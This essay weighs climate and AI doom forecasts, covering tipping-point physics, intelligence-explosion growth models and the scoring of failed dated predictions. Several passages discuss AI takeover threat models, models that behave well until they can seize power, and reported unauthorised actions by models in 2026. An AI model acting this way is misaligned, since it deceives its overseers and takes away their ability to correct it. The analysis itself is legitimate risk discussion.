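### The "if" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares make their prediction conditional in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they do not claim that superintelligence is inevitable. In the opening calculation, they would put the chance of doom if it is built at 0.95 or more, and they would campaign to lower the 0.8 chance that it is built.

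Their demands follow from this. The treaty they want would enforce MIRI's worldwide ban and might limit anyone outside international monitoring to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. If diplomacy failed, governments would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by force. These proposals are extreme, but they would be pointless if their supporters thought the outcome was settled. A critic can accept that the prediction is conditional and still reject the 0.95 estimate, or argue that the treaty would be unenforceable or too dangerous.

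Delay also has some value for people this pessimistic. A reader commenting on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* says that some of them see no promise in any current safety research. They want a short delay mainly because it might lead to a long one, perhaps long enough for a later generation of researchers with enhanced intelligence to solve the problem. Such a delay would lower the chance of doom once advanced AI is built, as well as postponing the danger.

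### Fatalism among AI pessimists

Some AI pessimists sound fatalistic. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, The Atlantic, 2025) describes them as moving towards "a sort of fatalism" and quotes Soares as saying "We've run out of time" to develop adequate technical safeguards. On this account, they could only raise the alarm. A month later, Michigan Public (2025) reported Soares as saying that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI, which implies that some was left. The two remarks are compatible, because Soares had given up on making superintelligence safe in time but not on persuading governments to prevent it.

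Yudkowsky had gone further in a blog post dated 1 April 2022, in which he called survival unattainable, partly because he did not expect humanity to try very hard. Because it was April Fools' Day, some readers were unsure how literally to take him. His later campaign for a treaty suggests that he either became more hopeful or thought a very small chance was worth pursuing.

People can become more hopeful about how much time is left while becoming less hopeful about politics. Some people interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* were relieved by signs that advanced AI was further off than they had feared. "Thank God we have more time," said researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, thought AI policy was getting worse. Having more time does little to reassure someone who expects governments to waste it. The relief may also have been premature, given the AI Futures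 Project's forecast for 2027.

### When the condition looks politically impossible

Most of the claims on both sides are conditional. Nicholas and colleagues think collapse is plausible if governments fail to act, and Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain if someone builds superintelligence. McPherson is an exception, because he thinks extinction is coming whatever anyone does. Bendell and Franzen fall in between. They think some serious damage is now physically unavoidable, but they predict collapse or apocalypse largely because they expect that people will not do enough.

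Any conditional warning can become a prediction of certain catastrophe if someone decides the condition won't be met. Someone who starts with "everyone dies unless governments agree to a ban" and decides that governments never will ends up with "everyone dies". The logic is valid, but the conclusion is no more certain than the political forecast behind it, which neither climate physics nor computer science can provide. The change is easy to miss because people go on quoting evidence about ice or algorithms.

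A small political chance can still matter a lot, but someone who rounds it down to zero would never start a campaign to raise it. Suppose a ban on superintelligence would work but has only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Without a ban, someone is sure to build it, with the same 0.95 chance of doom as before. The risk is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. A campaign that raised the chance of a ban to 10 per cent would lower the risk to about 86 per cent. Doom would still be by far the most likely outcome, but the risk would have fallen by almost 5 percentage points, more than it fell under the same treaty for the sceptic who put the danger at 0.1.

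## Is there a point after which it is too late?

A campaign to prevent a catastrophe is worth running only before the point of no return, the last moment when action could still prevent it. Climate doomists think that moment has passed, while most people who fear AI think it is still ahead, perhaps only a few years away. Both groups place it where some process starts to reinforce itself, though such a process doesn't always run away. In each field, a short equation gives the condition under which it does.

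### When does warming run away?

Suppose that extra carbon dioxide warms the planet by 1°C directly. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and say that this and other feedbacks add 0.5°C. That half-degree then adds another 0.25°C, and so on. The feedback gain, f, is the warming that each round adds as a fraction of the round before, which here is 0.5. Adding up all the rounds gives:

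total warming = direct warming / (1 − f)

With f = 0.5, the feedbacks double the direct warming and then the temperature settles. Warming continues without any further push only if f is 1 or more, because each round then adds at least as much as the last.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would directly warm the planet by about 1.2°C. The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, 3°C, implies a feedback gain, f, of about 0.6, and the top of its very likely range, 5°C, implies 0.76. The same error in f changes the total warming more as f approaches 1. Raising f from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 1°C, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds another 2°C. The IPCC's estimate leaves out some slow feedbacks, such as carbon from thawing permafrost. Even so, the evidence indicates that feedbacks amplify warming but do not sustain it by themselves.

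Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) say in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* that most self-reinforcing feedbacks in the climate are of this limited kind. These include two that doomists often cite. Arctic summer sea ice has shrunk roughly in line with cumulative emissions, and the paper identifies no threshold beyond which it would keep shrinking if warming stopped. Frozen methane under the sea floor has many small local thresholds at different temperatures, so the total release stays roughly proportional to the warming.

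### How an ice sheet tips

Individual parts of the climate can run away even if the whole planet does not. The surface of the Greenland ice sheet is high up, where the air is cold. As it melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Snowfall makes up for the loss below a certain global temperature, but above it the sinking surface keeps the melt going even if the world gets no warmer. Cooling back to just below that temperature would not necessarily restore the ice, because Greenland seems to regain full cover only when the world is within about 0.3 to 0.5°C of its pre-industrial temperature.

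Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on land that is below sea level and slopes down inland. Warm seawater pushes back the line where the ice lifts off the ground and floats. As that line retreats, it reaches thicker ice, which flows out faster, causing further retreat. At Thwaites Glacier, the line was about 30 kilometres from an undersea ridge in 2022 and retreating by about a kilometre a year. Armstrong McKay and colleagues thought the glacier's eventual collapse might already be inevitable.

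They estimated thresholds for each system from ancient climates, observations and models. Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026), in *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, give a list that includes later revisions. These are some of the main entries, with ranges in brackets:

| System | Warming at which it may tip | Time it takes to change |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C (1.0–1.5) | 10 years |
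| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Land permafrost | 1.5°C (1.0–2.3) | 200 years (100–300) |
| North Atlantic subpolar gyre | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years (5–50) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years (15–300) |

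In 2022, the estimated threshold for coral reefs was 1.5°C. According to the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), the world has now warmed by about 1.4°C and reefs are already crossing their threshold. The report also puts two other systems at risk below 2°C: the Amazon, once deforestation is taken into account, and the AMOC, the system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. The best estimate for the AMOC is still 4°C, but 2°C is near the bottom of a very wide range, so it could collapse early.

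Most of these changes would have little effect on the planet's average temperature. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that losing the Greenland ice sheet would add about 0.13°C, and partial dieback of the Amazon about 0.1°C. A large-scale permafrost collapse, which they think would take about 4°C of warming, would add 0.2 to 0.4°C. Collapse of the AMOC would cool the world by about 0.5°C on average, while disrupting monsoons and making northern Europe much colder. The main danger is therefore to coasts, harvests and ecosystems. A list of tipping points is poor evidence for runaway heating, but it doesn't rule out the worst cases. Tipping one system generally makes others more likely to tip, and in one model clouds over the tropical oceans break up beyond about 6°C of warming, which could push the planet into a much hotter state.

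### Crossing a threshold is not the same as tipping

An ice sheet responds so slowly that the temperature could rise past its threshold and fall again before ice loss became self-sustaining. Ritchie and colleagues describe a rule for such cases, in which doubling the overshoot cuts the time available to a quarter. If a system could spend 100 years at 0.1°C above its threshold with a 1 per cent risk of tipping, it could spend only 25 years at 0.2°C above it with the same risk. Coral reefs can die within a decade, which leaves almost no time for the temperature to fall back.

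They also estimate how many systems would tip at different levels of warming. If warming settled at 1.5°C, it would be about as likely as not that three would tip. At 2°C the number rises to five, and at 3°C eight would probably tip. If warming peaked at 2°C but returned to 1.5°C within a century, the number would fall from five back to three.

Governments are not on course to use this grace period. Cooling the planet would require removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, and a return to 1.5°C by 2100 looks feasible only if warming peaks at about 1.8°C or lower. Current policies lead to about 2.6°C, according to the estimate Ritchie and colleagues use. They say warming would eventually have to fall to about 1°C to protect the ice sheets. The speed of warming matters too, because in some models rapid warming tips the AMOC before temperatures reach any fixed threshold.

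### How 1.5°C came to be heard as a cliff

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. They were choosing how much harm to accept, and they relied more on evidence about economic damage and the danger to vulnerable countries than on any physical threshold. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

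In 2018, when 2030 was twelve years away, a Guardian headline said the world had 12 years to limit climate catastrophe. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change, though she later said she had not meant it literally. By then, a milestone on the way to one policy target had become a date for the end of the world. Kate Marvel, a climate scientist then at NASA, objected that climate change is a slope, not a cliff. Myles Allen, who helped write the IPCC report, asked protesters to stop saying that something terrible would happen to the whole world in 2030.

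In 2024 the world had its first calendar year above 1.5°C of warming. This did not break the Paris limit, which refers to an average over decades. But a climate advocate writing in *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that the movement was on the defensive, explaining that it hadn't lost and hastily adopting the message that "every fraction of a degree matters". Reef scientists had more reason than most to treat a single year as significant, because one hot season can kill coral. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) cite 2024 when explaining why they think reefs are passing their threshold.

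The University of Exeter's report uses the new message but also warns that waiting for proof that a tipping point has been crossed would be "too late". The two statements are consistent, because every fraction of a degree affects the total damage and some systems also have a point after which they can't be saved. People who hear both might understandably remember only the warning.

### Should scientists stop talking about tipping points?

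Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025, published online December 2024) that the phrase "tipping points" does more harm than good. They say it covers changes that have little in common. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible but, on a human timescale, not abrupt. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice seems to be neither irreversible nor self-sustaining, yet it often appears in reviews of tipping points. Even the AMOC may lack a definite threshold, because in some models it collapses in one run and survives in another with the same emissions.

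They also object to treating a political limit as a physical one. If scientists knew that disaster began at precisely 1.50°C, it might be worth almost any effort to stop at 1.49°C, including spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The real thresholds are too uncertain to justify that. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that even people at the climate negotiations commonly confused the political limit with a physical threshold. Kopp and colleagues expect this confusion to encourage doomism, and Kopp told Grist, an environmental magazine, that scientists could lose credibility if the world passed 1.5°C and nothing obvious happened. They would rather speak of "potential surprises" and say how abrupt or reversible each one is.

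Tim Lenton, who helped establish the term "tipping point" in climate science and leads the University of Exeter's report, replied in the same Grist article that they had misrepresented efforts to clarify the term. He worried that readers might think tipping points did not exist, and said that in his experience the idea helps people understand the risk.

Lenton is right that criticizing the phrase doesn't change the physics of a melting ice sheet. But Kopp and colleagues make the stronger argument about deadlines. The ranges in the table run from 0.8°C to 8°C and overlap heavily, so nobody can use them to set one temperature, let alone one year, after which it is too late for the planet.

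In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) propose a more modest repair. They would separate the threshold from the "tipping event", a lasting and disproportionate change driven by a self-amplifying feedback. They warn that tipping theory could otherwise lose its standing, as catastrophe theory did after its vogue in the 1970s, when people applied it too loosely. The distinction would also help the public, who would no longer hear "we have passed the threshold" as "the ice sheet is lost".

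### The condition for an intelligence explosion

Dahlgren compares the start of recursive self-improvement in AI with a tipping point. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that such self-improvement would cause an "intelligence explosion". As with warming, the explosion follows only if the feedback is strong enough.

Let S be the capability of AI software, measured by how much research it can do in a year on a fixed stock of chips, and let R be all the research done so far. Suppose that capability grows as a power of research:

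S = R^r

The exponent r measures how well research pays off. If r = 1, doubling all past research doubles capability. If r is lower, good ideas are getting harder to find faster than they help. Once AI does all the research, its capability also determines how fast research accumulates, so R grows at a rate equal to S, or R^r. Each doubling of R then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the results are:

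| r | Length of the fifth doubling | Long-run course |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | growth continues, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1.0 | 12 months | steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 7 months | infinite after about 7.7 years |
| 1.5 | 3 months | infinite after about 3.4 years |

When r is above 1, AI progress speeds up until it nears a limit, such as the best algorithms that the hardware allows, and r falls below 1. An r below 1 is less reassuring than a climate feedback gain below 1. Warming with a gain below 1 settles at a fixed temperature, while AI with an r below 1 keeps improving and could still reach superintelligence, though more slowly.

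Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, had earlier found about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and a value above 1 for image recognition. Researchers estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with rough measures of the effort behind them, such as the number of researchers. In AI, the supply of chips grew over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from better ideas and how much from running more experiments.

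A limited supply of chips could also prevent an explosion directly. An AI company with a million automated researchers would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Suppose that, as a result, the pace of research grows only as S to the power 0.6. The relevant exponent is then 0.6 × r, so an r of 1.2 becomes 0.72, which is below 1, and the explosion fizzles out. An estimate can fall above or below 1 depending on whether it allows enough for this delay.

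AI companies are already seeing some acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and the update calculates from this that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is strong evidence that AI now does a good deal of useful research, but it does not measure r. A company could speed up once, when it automates much of its research, and then slow down as ideas become harder to find. Showing that r is above 1 would require doublings that keep getting shorter without extra chips or staff.

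Lifland and colleagues also report that in a simple model by Davidson, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year. But the model assumes that better software alone can sustain the explosion, which is what the dispute over r is about.

### The first critical try

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs a system strong enough to kill everyone. All the evidence that alignment methods work will come from weaker systems. Those systems could not have seized power if they had tried, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what a system that could seize power would do.

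Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky treats two separate claims as one. He agrees that people must not fail at the critical moment, but disagrees that they can learn little beforehand, since researchers can study deception and loss of control in systems too weak to do lasting damage. The unauthorised actions by models at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 support his view to some extent, because they were real failures that people survived and could investigate. They would support it more if developers could show that their fixes change a model's goals rather than just train it to pass the next test.

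There would be a first dangerous system even if progress were slow, so the argument does not depend on an explosion. But r affects how hard the problem is. At r = 0.8 in the table above, researchers would have almost two years to study the systems produced during the fifth doubling, and at r = 1.5 they would have three months.

### Losing before the takeover

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the date that matters in an AI takeover is the day when people who want to reduce the risk lose the ability to do much about it. That day could come years before the AI takes over, just as a chess player can have a lost position long before checkmate.

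The catastrophic ending of *AI 2027* comes in 2030, but the decisive moment is in late 2027, when a company's oversight committee votes to keep using a system despite evidence that it is misaligned. At that point the company is still running normally and nobody has been hurt. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now similarly warn that if a real company used a misaligned automated researcher to build its own successors, humanity would be in an extremely bad position.

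The idea is plausible, but it makes claims about the point of no return hard to refute, because anyone can say that the point passed last year and the consequences have yet to appear. Bendell's claim about a climate point of no return has the same weakness.

### What could people observe in advance?

Climate scientists can measure the temperature, the height of the Greenland ice and the retreat of Thwaites Glacier. They can also look for slower recovery from small disturbances, which tends to occur when a system is near a threshold. Researchers have found signs of this in the AMOC and the Amazon, but Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) caution in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that such signals can have other explanations. Ritchie and colleagues add that no comparable method can detect that a system has crossed its threshold before it visibly starts to change.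 Greenland could therefore have crossed its threshold already without scientists being able to tell.

AI researchers can measure how much of the work AI does and how fast progress is, but the acceleration still surprised people who study it full time. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive forecast. The most important question is whether a system has the goals its makers intended or is only behaving well until it can win, and researchers have no reliable way to measure that.

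AI is easier to study in one respect, because a company can run the same model thousands of times in simulated situations before releasing it, while climate scientists can't run repeated experiments on the real Atlantic. But climate scientists can study the past, including warm periods when the sea was up to 10 to 13 metres higher than today, whereas AI researchers have no earlier superintelligence to examine.

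### Too late for what?

"Too late" can mean too late to prevent all harm, or too late to reduce it. It is clearly too late to prevent all harm from climate change, since many reefs are dying and some further sea-level rise is unavoidable. It is not too late to reduce the harm, and on present evidence no level of warming would make it so. Someone who has given up on 1.5°C still has good reason to prefer 2°C to 3°C, because fewer systems would tip and the ice sheets would take longer to melt. The two meanings coincide only for particular losses, such as an extinct species or a submerged island. They would coincide for humanity as a whole only if McPherson were right about extinction.

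In the kind of AI takeover Yudkowsky expects, nobody can correct the superintelligence once it is in control, so it is then too late to limit the harm as well as to prevent it. This is not true of every danger from AI. Governments can limit the damage from cyberattacks, fraud or lost jobs after it has begun, and people who were gradually losing influence to machines might regain some of it.

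## What happened when predicted dates passed?

Claims about a point of no return are hard to check, but a dated prediction can be checked once its date passes. Several of the best-known climate dates have passed. The most closely watched AI dates fall in the next few years.

### McPherson: "no humans on Earth by 2026"

McPherson made his most famous prediction in an interview with the economist Rajani Kanth, published as *On Imminent Human Extinction* (Kanth, 2018): "Specifically, I predict that there will be no humans on Earth by 2026." He had once expected extinction in about a century, then moved the date to 2050, 2035, 2030 and finally 2025. He left some room for error by saying that a few people would survive for some years after humanity lost its habitat.

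He had made many shorter-term predictions too. The hosts of the environmentalist podcast Crazy Town, whose organisation used to publish McPherson's writing, collected some of them in *How to Lose Friends and Demoralize People* (2023):

| Year | What McPherson predicted |
|---|---|
| 2007 | The American trucking industry would collapse by 2012 |
| 2008 | Civilisation would end by 2018 |
| 2012 | Global warming would kill much of humanity by 2020 |
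| 2017 | The world would be 6°C above its baseline by mid-2018 |
| June 2018 | Industrial civilisation was about to collapse, in September 2018 (implied) |

None of this happened. McPherson was sometimes more cautious in person. According to Eugene Weekly's *Radical Predictions*, he told an Oregon audience in 2015 that humanity had 10 to 20 years at best, and added, "I could be wrong."

In *Uninhabitable Earth Draws Near* (McPherson, 2026), dated 24 November, McPherson wrote that he was "pleasantly surprised" that humans still existed. He admitted that he had "incorrectly predicted our extinction", but said he had based the prediction on other scholars' work, and asked disappointed readers to curse him silently for quoting them. This shifts too much of the blame to those scholars, who had published findings about feedbacks and habitat loss. It was mostly McPherson who turned those findings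 into an extinction date. He gave no new date, but still thinks the future may be short.

Opponents of climate policy had also noticed the date. In June 2026 the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That published Worrall's *Oh No, We're All Dead* (2026), which presented McPherson's forecast as one of many failed climate prophecies.

### Wadhams and the ice-free Arctic

Wadhams, whose work Bendell used, is a leading expert on sea ice, so his failed dates are more surprising than McPherson's. Scientists usually call the Arctic "ice-free" when less than one million square kilometres of ice remains, because some ice lingers along the coasts. In September 2012 the ice reached a record low of 3.41 million square kilometres, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post*. That year Wadhams told the Scotsman, as quoted by Carbon Brief, "It is truly the case that it will be all gone by 2015."

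The Arctic did not become ice-free by the dates Wadhams had first given, and in June 2016 he made a new prediction. *Arctic could become ice-free for first time in more than 100,000 years* (Johnston, 2016) quotes him as saying that the ice "may well disappear" that September, and that "if it doesn't do it this year, it will do it next year". He was also "convinced" that 2016 would at least break the record low set in 2012. By August he was predicting an ice-free summer in 2017 or 2018. The 2016 minimum, reported by The Telegraph, was about 4.14 million square kilometres, well above the record low. When an interviewer pointed out that his earlier dates had failed and asked if he was being alarmist, Wadhams said no, arguing that the trend was clearly towards zero and that chance could add or remove ice in any one year.

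A decade later the Arctic still has summer ice. The 2026 minimum was 4.60 million square kilometres, tied with three other years for the tenth lowest on record, according to *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) from NSIDC, the American centre that tracks snow and ice. Wadhams was right that the loss is large. Thoman's *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026) puts the typical minimum 34 per cent below its early-1980s level. But Thoman also finds no significant trend since 2007, so the steep fall that Wadhams extrapolated had already begun to level off when he made these forecasts.

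Other scientists had objected at the time and forecast later dates, which have not yet passed. In Science Feedback's *Analysis of "Next year or the year after"* (2016), reviewers said that climate models projected an ice-free September around 2050 if emissions stayed high. Jennifer Francis, an Arctic researcher, told Johnston that she expected one between 2030 and 2050.

### How mainstream projections have done

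The better test of mainstream climate science is global temperature, which scientists have been projecting for half a century. Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later temperatures. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Some of the others got the physics about right but the emissions wrong, and once the researchers corrected for that, 14 of the 17 matched.

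Some climate projections were too high and others too low. In 1990 the IPCC projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. The actual rate over the next three decades was about 0.2°C per decade, at the bottom of that range. The reviewers of Wadhams's claims acknowledged that Arctic sea ice loss had been somewhat faster than most models predicted.

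This is a good record of forecasting temperature, and McPherson's failures don't damage it, because his dates never came from these models. But nobody has a comparable record of forecasting how many people will die at a given temperature.

### Hallam's billions of deaths

Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, has made the most widely heard predictions of that kind. In an August 2019 interview with Stephen Sackur (BBC World News, 2019), he said he was talking about "the slaughter, death and starvation of six billion people this century", and added, "That's what the science predicts." He also said that humanity faced "mass starvation in the next ten years" and that the capitalist system would destroy itself in the same period.

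Scientists who examined the first claim for Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam* found no published study that supported it. Amber Kerr, who studies agriculture, could not see how deaths from hunger would exceed the low hundreds of millions, even in the worst case. Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist, accepted that science does not predict six billion deaths, but thought nobody could confidently rule them out, especially if climate change led to nuclear war. His point is reasonable, but it supports a much weaker claim than Hallam's.

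Hallam now cites a different number. He says British insurance experts found that 4 billion people could die at 3°C of warming, and he has co-founded a campaign called 4 Billion Dead. In climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), the tipping-points researcher David Armstrong McKay traced the figure to a table in a 2025 report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. The table, labelled "not a prediction or central scenario", shows how a risk dashboard might work. One of its authors confirmed to Armstrong McKay that the death tolls were not based on any specific scientific analysis.

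Some of the confusion was honest, since newspapers had also reported the numbers as findings. But Hallam goes further than the newspapers by calling 4 billion a minimum.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky also made predictions that failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". He wanted superintelligence to come first because he thought people were virtually certain to misuse nanotechnology. In 2001 he expected his own institute to build an AI that would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

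Yudkowsky has disowned this work, telling readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happened to have the same name. In essays from 2008 he described his mistakes, including his youthful belief that a superintelligence would automatically be moral. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2022 that the early dates still matter when people decide how far to defer to Yudkowsky, because he had been confident then too. The early dates do count for something, though much less than a failed prediction from last year would.

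One of Yudkowsky's later forecasts did better. In 2022 he and Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the probability at less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at more than 16. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. Both had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky's forecast was closer.

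### *AI 2027*, lengthened and then shortened

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians (the dates by which they thought arrival was as likely as not) were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. People often leave out the medians and summarise *AI 2027* as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027.

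The most likely year can easily come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 per cent to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, 10 per cent to 2029 and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total does not pass 50 per cent until 2029, and there is an 80 per cent chance that 2027 is wrong. The authors said this at the time, but many readers, unsurprisingly, remembered only the title they had chosen.

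By November 2025 Kokotajlo was giving his date as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested renaming the scenario.

In February 2026 they graded it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario put in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months and arrive in December 2027. The individual results varied a good deal:

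- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had companies reaching that level in June.
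- The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 104 per cent of the pace in the authors' model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The 65 per cent figure also depends on the method of averaging. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them into categories, gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so anyone can redo the calculations. By July, new data had raised their estimate to about 75 per cent, and in August they put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

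Their forecasts had meanwhile become shorter. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained in April that AI had been improving at coding faster than they expected, and that one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had particularly impressed Kokotajlo. They made another, smaller change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). These are their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding:

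| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds again in November because of METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, and is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

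The authors have therefore moved their dates in both directions and given reasons each time, as forecasters should. But changes this large also show how imprecise the dates were. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved about two years closer in less than eight months. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving after October 2070. The November update relies heavily on a single, very uncertain estimate from METR, so it is too early to say that the original scenario has been vindicated.

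### How much should one miss count?

If a forecaster is perfectly reliable, events they give a 30 per cent chance will fail to happen 70 per cent of the time. One miss is therefore weak evidence against that forecaster, but strong evidence against someone who claimed to be certain.

A likelihood ratio measures how much a failed prediction should change a reader's trust in a forecaster. It divides the probability of the result if the forecaster is reliable by its probability if the forecaster is not. Suppose that events a reliable forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, while those an alarmist gives the same chance happen only 10 per cent of the time. When such an event fails to happen, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. A reader who was 50 per cent confident that the forecaster was reliable should lower that confidence only to 44 per cent.

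If both of them say 99 per cent and the alarmist's events still happen only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio after a miss is 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1 in 90, and the reader's belief should fall from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. Ten misses at 30 per cent would lower it from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent, provided the events were independent. Wadhams's predictions were not independent, because he gave repeated dates for the same event, but he stated several of them as near-certainties, so they still count heavily against his judgement on this subject.

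The Brier score measures accuracy over many forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

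On the mathematics contest, a forecast of 16 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.71 and one of 8 per cent gets 0.85. Both scores are poor, and the likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour is weak evidence that he is the better forecaster. No one can calculate a Brier score for Wadhams's "may well disappear" without deciding what probability he meant.

Nobody would survive to confirm a correct extinction forecast, so anyone who checks one after its date will find that it failed, however good the forecaster was. A perfect record of failure is therefore weaker evidence against a forecaster than it seems. But McPherson also predicted 6°C of warming in 2018 and the end of American trucking, which plenty of people would have survived to confirm, and those predictions failed too. People who forecast extinction are best judged on the events they expect along the way, and *AI 2027* is unusually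 useful for this because it includes so many.

Yudkowsky partly got around the problem in 2017 by making a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. He made the bet half in jest, so the odds are not a reliable guide to how likely he thought that outcome was.

### Which predictions are still open?

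Some recent claims can also be checked within a few years. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that viewers did not need to worry about that scenario. *There are no words*, on the website of Hallam's new climate campaign, 4 Billion Dead, claims that the world is on track for 3°C by 2050.

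| Prediction | Who made it | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | January 2028 |
| 35 to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | January 2028 |
| Mass starvation, and the end of capitalism, within ten years | Hallam, 2019 | August 2029 |
| AI ends the world before 2030 (a bet) | Yudkowsky, 2017 | January 2030 |
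| Humans might not be here in five years | Coxon, 2026 | September 2031 |
| More than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Hubinger, 2026 | 2036 |
| First ice-free Arctic summer between 2030 and 2050 | Francis, 2016 | 2050 at the latest |
| 3°C of warming by 2050 | 4 Billion Dead, 2026 | 2050 |
| Six billion climate deaths this century | Hallam, 2019 | 2100 |

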